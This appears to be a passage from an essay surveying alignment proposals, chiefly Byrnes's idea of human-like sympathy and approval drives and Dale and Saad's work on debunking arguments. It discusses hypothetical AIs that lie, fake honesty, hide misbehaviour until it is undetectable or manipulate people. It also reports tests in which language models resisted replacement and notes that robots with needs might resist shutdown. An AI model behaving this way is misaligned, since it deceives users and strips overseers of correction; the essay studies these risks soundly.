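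Other researchers have varied the method. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes calculating what a selfish player and a morally motivated one would choose in a version of the same game, then training GPT-4o to copy those choices. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that moral rewards helped a fairly large model keep behaving well under pressure, though it became less accurate on a test of moral judgement. The evidence for this benefit was weaker in smaller models.

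### Human-like drives for a future AI

Byrnes has a more ambitious proposal, for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that someone has discovered how the human brain learns and built a machine that learns the same way. Rewards would shape the machine's goals for as long as it ran. He expects that the wrong rewards would make it ruthless, and that it would lie and cheat whenever that served its goals. But its programmers could choose the rewards, and Byrnes asks whether they should model some of them on human ones.

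He focuses on four human drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to be well regarded, and he believes it grows into pride and self-image in people. The other two are the same drives reversed and directed at enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering enjoyable, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights.

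Byrnes would leave out the last two. In his theory, the brain treats each person as more of a friend or more of an enemy, and this setting decides which pair of drives operates, so programmers could fix it at "friend". He thinks an AI without spite would still oppose bullies, because sympathy for the victims and ordinary planning would be enough to make it do so. He is less sure that spite can be removed without side effects. He thinks people understand one another's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, and an AI with no capacity for spite might not understand a spiteful person. Programmers might therefore have to keep a trace of it, perhaps only during training.

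He wants both of the remaining drives because sympathy alone could be disastrous. An AI that wanted only to maximise people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI proud of being honest, following social norms and respecting what people want.

To build these drives, programmers would first need the AI to have concepts of human emotions that the reward program could locate. The AI might learn what sadness is by watching many videos of people, and the programmers would then search its network for the concept and label it. Alternatively, the AI could have emotions of its own and learn to recognise them in others. Byrnes leans towards the first approach, but neither is close to ready, because nobody has a complete account of human emotions.

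The AI would also have to apply these concepts to the people around it. Existing software can detect faces and speech, and a small reward for paying attention to people could keep the AI interested in them. Its thoughts about their feelings would then have to trigger the sympathy and approval rewards. Videos might be enough for sympathy, but a person in a video can't approve or disapprove of the AI, so Approval Reward would need live conversation. The programmers could decide whose approval counted, whereas parents have little control over whom their teenagers admire.

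Even so, an AI can win approval by seeming honest. Byrnes thinks this is easier to learn than honesty itself, because people react to how the AI comes across. He would therefore also make it strongly dislike feeling confused, hoping it would come to take pride in finding things out and explaining them truthfully, as he thinks he did. He says he hates the resulting plan and expects it to fail, but the other plans he can think of look worse to him.

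If it did work, the drives would still be operating years later, unlike the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, so they might pull the AI's values back after a disturbance. But programmers can edit a reward, and a capable AI might be able to edit its own. Byrnes believes an AI with these drives would choose to keep them, although he admits he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

### How the drives could fail

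Byrnes worries that the AI would care about the wrong things. It might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Detectors for faces and voices would give it a starting point, but learning would then change what it cares about, just as people can begin to care about bees after reading an essay about them. Sympathy Reward could itself cause the AI to care about too few people. If the thought of a suffering person is unpleasant, the AI can get relief by helping or by ceasing to regard that person as someone who matters, as Byrnes thinks people often do. The AI could therefore lose its concern for a whole group of people even if the programmed drive stayed unchanged.

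Byrnes also worries that an AI much more capable than anyone watching it might be able to rule out being caught, which people seldom can. An AI that simply feared exposure would wait to misbehave until it had a very good plan. One that craved admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. Byrnes hopes that pride in being honest would restrain the AI, as he thinks it can restrain people. If people turn out to need occasional real disapproval to stay decent, he suggests that programmers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it.

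That would be hard to test. Researchers can't safely give an AI absolute power to see what it does. They could simulate the situation, but a capable AI may suspect a simulation, so its good behaviour could come from either genuine pride or caution.

His third worry is about how the two drives combine. Sympathy mostly creates desires about outcomes, while approval also creates desires to be a certain kind of agent. Suppose an AI wants everyone to be blissful and also wants to respect social norms. It would refuse to drug people by force. But it might recommend slightly more passive entertainment each year and praise people who seemed content with it, respecting the current norms at every step, until the norms had changed and hardly anyone objected to being drugged.

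Byrnes, who argues both sides of this question, suggests that an AI that cared about its own character might look back over the years, notice that it had been manipulating people, and stop. He also points out that with extremely weak sympathy, the desire for bliss would have no effect, and with extremely strong sympathy it would override everything else, so some strength in between should let both matter. This is reasonable, but the workable range might be narrow, and nobody knows where it is. Even if someone found it, the AI would keep learning, and a balance that held in its first year might not hold in its tenth.

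### An AI that could be hurt

Byrnes would prefer to find an AI's concepts of emotion and attach rewards to them, which might not require it to feel anything as people do. In 2023 the neuroscientist Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* that feeling is essential. They pointed out that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions and respond with suitable words or expressions. They compared the result to a sociopath, who can read other people well without caring what happens to them. They proposed making machines vulnerable, with something like a body's needs, so that things could go well or badly for the machine itself. It could then use its own states to understand people's.

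A nursing robot, for example, might have to protect its joints from strain and keep its battery charged. If seeing a patient wince put it into a state like the one caused by an overloaded joint, it would have its own reason to handle the patient gently. Evidence from psychopaths and early brain injuries gives this idea some support.

But a robot with needs has a reason to protect itself, sometimes at a patient's expense, and one that must keep itself running has a reason to resist being switched off. In tests, language models with no bodily needs have already taken harmful steps to avoid being replaced, and adding such needs could make this worse. Sharing someone's distress also doesn't guarantee kindness. A nurse who can't bear a patient's pain may comfort the patient or leave the room, and the robot would need another motive to stay.

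There is also a moral objection. If the robot could really suffer, its makers would have created another being that could be harmed in order to protect those that already exist. Dale and Saad (2024) note in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that AI systems with moral status might have rights that the process of aligning them would violate. Such harm would be easier to accept if vulnerability were clearly necessary. The best way to find out would be to build two robots that differed only in whether they had needs of their own, and see which treated people better when doing so was inconvenient.

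### Should an AI's values keep changing?

Any AI that keeps learning raises two dilemmas that Byrnes has been unable to resolve. The first is whether its programmers should keep updating its gut reactions from some signal of what is good or bad, or stop at some point.

Imagine an AI that runs a care home and receives a penalty whenever a face-reading program reports that a resident is unhappy. This works for years, because unhappy residents look unhappy. Then a company invents a drug that keeps people smiling whatever they feel. If the AI's reactions are still updating, it will come to like the drug, since the program now reads every face as happy. If its programmers stopped the updates before the drug appeared, it may still object. But it will keep learning about the world, and what it learns may change its idea of what a person is. Suppose it comes to think of the residents as patterns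 of brain activity. The dislike it learned from sad faces may then no longer apply to anything it thinks about, so the AI could stop caring even though nobody had changed its reactions.

The second dilemma is whether to lock in some of today's values. British attitudes to same-sex relationships, for example, hardened in the 1980s before they softened. An AI locked into the majority view of 1983 would still have condemned gay couples in 2022, when most people no longer did. An AI that followed public opinion would have ended up approving, but it would have become harsher first, and nothing would have stopped it from continuing to do so if opinion had kept hardening.

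Locking in only the safest values doesn't remove the difficulty. Byrnes uses the example of a ban on torture. Without the ban, nobody can predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology. But people wrote the ban with human bodies in mind, so if the AI could run a copy of someone's mind, make it suffer and then delete it, it might be unclear whether the ban applied.

Byrnes finds both sides of each dilemma intuitively unacceptable, but if he had to choose, he would mostly let the AI keep updating and leave its values unlocked. Human societies already let their values change, and he hopes that an AI with foresight would protect the values it cared about most. He would also like it to discuss new technologies with people before anyone builds them. That would delay some of the troublesome changes, though philosophical thinking alone might still transform its concepts. So even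 the leading advocate of human-like drives doesn't want an AI's values to be as stable as possible. He relies on the drives to make the changes good, which assumes that the drives were good to begin with.

### Making bad values stable

Human drives support tribalism and revenge as well as kindness. Leaving spite out of an AI would help, but people don't need spite to be cruel to outsiders. The Ilongot headhunters won their community's admiration, and many of the killers in Rwanda described pressure from their own side. Approval Reward could produce similar behaviour in an AI if the people it admired wanted cruelty. Programmers could choose whom it admires, but that is only a protection if they choose well, and a government or company with bad aims could make an AI reliably loyal to that government or company. Drives that withstood a criminal's attempt to retrain an AI might also withstand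 its developers' attempt to correct a mistake.

Dale and Saad approach the problem through evolutionary debunking arguments. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone once gave you a pill that causes this belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Philosophers who make debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to moral values, because natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were correct. Such arguments have been used against the desire for retribution and against favouring our own species. Dale and Saad accept that the arguments are extremely controversial, but think anyone choosing values for an AI has to take them into account.

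If the arguments work, copying human drives would preserve values that people ought to doubt. But they may also cast doubt on the kind drives, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep those and drop the cruel ones. Sympathy evolved too, so its origin seems to count against it as much as revenge's does. Some philosophers reply that the arguments don't apply to impartial benevolence, but they would still apply to special sympathy for friends. Byrnes can still defend leaving out spite on the ground that it does harm, an ordinary moral reason that doesn't depend on where spite came from.

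An AI might also apply a debunking argument to its own drives, reasoning that programmers copied them from humans, whom natural selection had shaped. Dale and Saad compare this with a child who comes to distrust a strict religious upbringing. They doubt that developers could prevent this by hiding the arguments. A capable AI would probably find them or work them out, and it might infer from the secrecy that the arguments were good enough to change its mind. Training it to accept only sound debunking arguments could also go wrong. An AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species as tribal might decide that caring about friends and family is tribal too.

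A felt drive may be harder to argue away than a principle. Most parents who learn why evolution made them love their children keep loving them, because the children still delight them. This is probably the best reason to expect built-in drives to stabilise an AI's values. It applies equally to bad drives, since angry people seldom calm down when they learn why the desire for revenge evolved.

Dale and Saad are more cautious than Byrnes about how much an AI should update its values. They think it should err towards changing them too little in response to debunking arguments, provided that people can still correct it. Their reason is that the wrong response to such an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while the right one won't make a dangerous AI safe. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because Dale and Saad mainly worry about sudden changes that follow from an argument,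 and Byrnes about what happens over a long period of learning.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a small version, developers would train three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The developers would then show the copies invented evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad, and ask whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would block the killing. The design works only if inaction is safe, which Dale and Saad concede is false in combat or on a motorway. The members must also make different mistakes. Three copies of one model learned from the same human writing, so if that writing had left them all with the same prejudice, they might well vote unanimously to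 act on it.
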